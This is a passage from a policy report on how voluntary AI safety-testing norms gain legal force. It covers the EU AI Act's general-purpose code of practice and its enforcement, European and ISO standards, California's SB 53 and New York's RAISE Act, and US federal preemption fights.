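Buyers, insurers and courts can also give a norm force without a new statute. A ministry can write the norm into a purchase contract, so that a supplier that skips the tests is in breach. An insurer can charge more to cover an untested product. Courts can treat the norm as evidence of what a careful company would do. In an American case, *The T.J. Hooper*, two tugs lost their barges in a storm in 1928 because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 the appeal court held the owners of these two liable. A court could likewise find a developer careless for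 skipping a test that most of its rivals also skip, and a published norm would help the injured party argue that the test was reasonable. Courts can apply the norm this way only after someone has been harmed and can prove that the missing test mattered.

Finally, a treaty can adopt an agreed method, as the nuclear test ban treaty did with much of the seismologists' design. This is the slowest route, since that treaty is still not in force after thirty years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the EU is again seeking a global AI pact through the G7, G20 and UN. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it would take time.

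### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Act gives little detail on how to carry them out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that legislators added general-purpose AI late and left its rules underspecified. Formal standards would have taken too long, so the Act provided for a code of practice.

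The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code of practice, according to Euronews (2025). They chaired four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, civil society, universities and governments. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks, and model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The first draft received 354 written submissions.

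The chairs could settle disputes by rewriting the text without the participants' consent, so no company or campaign group could block a paragraph. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the finished code was adequate. The drafting process resembled the internet engineers' rough consensus more than the CCW's procedure, though the code's chairs did not have to show that they had answered every objection.

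Companies had no veto over the EU's AI code of practice, so they lobbied. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules on advanced AI. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes Meta calling the second draft "regulatory overreach". In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. The US government also wrote to the Commission to object. By the third draft, the chairs had dropped numerical performance indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead (European Commission, *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

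The final version of the EU's code for general-purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties it covers took effect. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is on the list. According to the Commission, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so a single refusal by a large developer leaves a sizeable gap.

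Companies that don't sign the code are still bound by the Act, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says they have to demonstrate compliance through other means. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, but not immunity, because the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### What the code requires on testing

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed than most company policies, but it leaves several important decisions to the developer.

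| Subject | What the code asks for | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risks it identifies | The scenarios to test |
| Timing | A full assessment before the model goes on the market, with lighter tests throughout its life | When the lighter tests take place |
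| Effort | Testers should be as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it | How much computing power is enough |
| Time for testers | At least 20 business days for most tests | Whether a particular test needs less |
| Outside testers | Qualified independent evaluators, with adequate access | Which evaluators to appoint |
| Reporting | Results, methods and at least five random samples from each relevant test, sent to the EU's AI Office | Whether to express the risk in numbers or words |
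| Consequence | No release unless the risks are acceptable | What counts as acceptable |

The last row shows the code's biggest weakness. A developer has to set measurable risk tiers, justify them and leave a safety margin. But the code has no fixed limit like the 50% in the model norm, so two companies can set different limits for the same danger. The AI Office can challenge a company's justification, so its officials may end up setting the limit case by case.

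The duty to use outside testers has two exceptions. A developer can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. It can also do so if it looked for qualified testers early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it has to count the missing test as extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while few evaluators exist, but it would be easy to abuse if the AI Office didn't check how hard the developer had looked.

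International testing work can also influence EU practice through the code. When developers list possible risks, they should take into account information from initiatives "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", if the AI Office has endorsed those initiatives for this purpose. The Network, which has since been renamed, could therefore affect what companies assess in Europe without an amendment to the code. A convener who wants this should ask the AI Office early what it needs to endorse a set of findings.

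### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties did. It can demand documents, access models to test them, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm Sorainen reports that rules adopted in July set out how the Commission will run its own evaluations, including through developers' APIs.

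Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would lose €200 million by delaying a model for proper tests. The maximum fine is €600 million, so skipping the tests pays unless the developer thinks the chance of that fine is at least one in three. An order to withdraw the model could cost it far more, so the power to issue such orders may deter large companies better than fines do.

The chance of detecting a violation depends on how many people enforce the rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that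 at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including the number of incidents and how the companies had changed their practices. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them.

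Chloé Touzet of the safety group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Nearly four months in, the Commission was still gathering information. It may be building careful cases, but it also has political reasons for caution. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

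### The slower route through standards committees

The code is meant to serve until European standards take over, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to write a standard, and national bodies comment and vote on it. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers, which is stronger protection than the code offers.

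The Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, show how slow this can be. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards by April 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that late standards were one of the official reasons for the postponement.

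The Commission had proposed that the start date depend on when standards were ready, with a latest possible date. The adopted law sets fixed dates instead. This is a useful precedent for AI testing because companies help write the standards, and they shouldn't be able to delay the start by slowing down the committee.

International standards are no quicker. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, while the EU's code took less than ten months from its first plenary to publication. ISO's main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of December 2023, covers how organisations should manage their use and development of AI but does not specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

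Standards committees still have advantages. Their procedures are set in advance, countries outside the EU can take part in ISO's work, and a ballot gives the result more authority than a text written by appointed chairs. A convener could send them the parts of a norm that change slowly, such as definitions and the format of test reports, and keep the tests themselves in the annex.

The EU has since used a code for another part of the Act. Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) describes a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, which the Commission also accepts as a way to show compliance with a binding duty.

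### State laws in the United States

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and the legislature amended it in 2026. Both place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
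|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duty on testing | Publish a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments before releasing a new model | Much the same |
| Outside audit | Not required, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved | Not required; a new state office oversees developers |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report within 72 hours |
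| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law prescribes a particular test. Instead, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. This gives legal force to the kind of document that companies agreed to write at the Seoul summit, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

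California's law also draws on voluntary practice by requiring large developers to explain how their frameworks use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". An international testing norm could qualify, and a company that ignored it would have a visible gap in its explanation. This is weaker than a duty to follow the norm, but a convener can easily write the norm in a form that companies can cite.

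The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.005% for one at $20 billion. The laws will probably work mainly through publicity and lawsuits, at least until a state can show many separate violations.

### Federal attempts to override the states

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law that overrides these statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict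 with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no power to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Political pressure has achieved more than these legal theories. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI bill and called the bill "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that it had passed a House committee without dissent but failed in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

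The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published an outline of a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

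It may be hard to tell which of two laws is stronger. Suppose the federal law requires companies to be audited every two years and to publish the results, while a state law requires annual audits but lets them keep the results private. Each law is stricter in one respect, so a court would have to decide which is stronger overall. Congress could avoid this by comparing the laws one duty at a time.

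Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, which makes a federal minimum more likely than a ban on state laws. But their 56 Senate seats fall short of the 60 usually needed to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill. The technology industry still wants one national rule. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA argued that inconsistent requirements are particularly expensive for small businesses. That is a fair concern about AI law in general, since CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but it applies less to frontier testing. California, New York, the Utah bill and the FRONTIER Act all use the same computing threshold, and the state measures exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

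### Do voluntary norms prepare law or delay it?

On the optimistic view, legislators learn from voluntary norms what works, and California's law is the best evidence for this. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, sixteen promised at Seoul in May 2024 to publish them, and California made them compulsory in 2025. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed. The EU code, common company policies and California's law now overlap enough that METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines them in a single document.

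Critics answer that voluntary norms give governments and companies an excuse to put off law. In August 2025, while California was considering its bill, OpenAI wrote to the governor proposing that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid duplicate rules, but its proposal would have let a voluntary signature replace the state's requirements. The Trump administration has likewise signed a voluntary accord with developers while opposing state laws that would bind them. The UN's cyber norms, agreed in 2015, are still voluntary.

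The EU's experience supports neither view very well, because the statute came before the code. The code filled in the details of a law that already had a start date, which gave companies a reason to negotiate and later to sign. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that companies had pressed the Commission to delay enforcement. Their lobbying over a voluntary text suggests that they expected it to matter legally.

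Voluntary practice may affect a law's content more than its chances of passing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits and guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing for federal rules instead, and the governor vetoed it. The law California enacted a year later requires much less and stays close to what leading companies were already doing. New York's legislature also passed a stricter version first, in June 2025. That version would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban and moved closer to California's.

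Existing practice may make a law easier to pass, as the optimists argue, but it may also lower the law's requirements towards that practice, as the critics argue. A weak norm could therefore lead to a weak statute, so a convener shouldn't accept poor wording on outside testing in the hope that parliaments will fix it later. Without a deadline, governments can also call the voluntary phase temporary indefinitely, so the norm should set a date by which participating governments will decide whether to legislate, and specify the evidence they will consider.

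### Signs that a norm is hardening

A convener can watch for four changes:

- **Named duties.** "Companies should test responsibly" becomes a list of things that a particular company or official must do. In October 2026 the Commission published a report, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which interprets one part of the voluntary code with the methods lawyers use for statutes and ends with a detailed checklist.
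- **Deadlines.** A fixed date, such as those in the Digital Omnibus, is a stronger sign than a promise to act once standards or tests are ready.
- **Outside checks.** Someone the company doesn't choose can test the model or demand records. The Commission now has this power, while California relies mostly on what developers publish.
- **Penalties.** A breach costs money, a contract or access to a market, and somebody has the staff to impose that cost. A large maximum fine is weak evidence until a regulator opens a case.

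Of the four signs, penalties are the easiest to misread, because legislators can add a large fine to a duty that is too vague to enforce. The signs can also reverse. Colorado removed testing requirements after companies and the federal government attacked its law, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules by a year or more. At each review, a convener should therefore compare the current text, including any guidance from the regulator, with the previous version, and ask the regulator how many staff it has assigned to enforcement.
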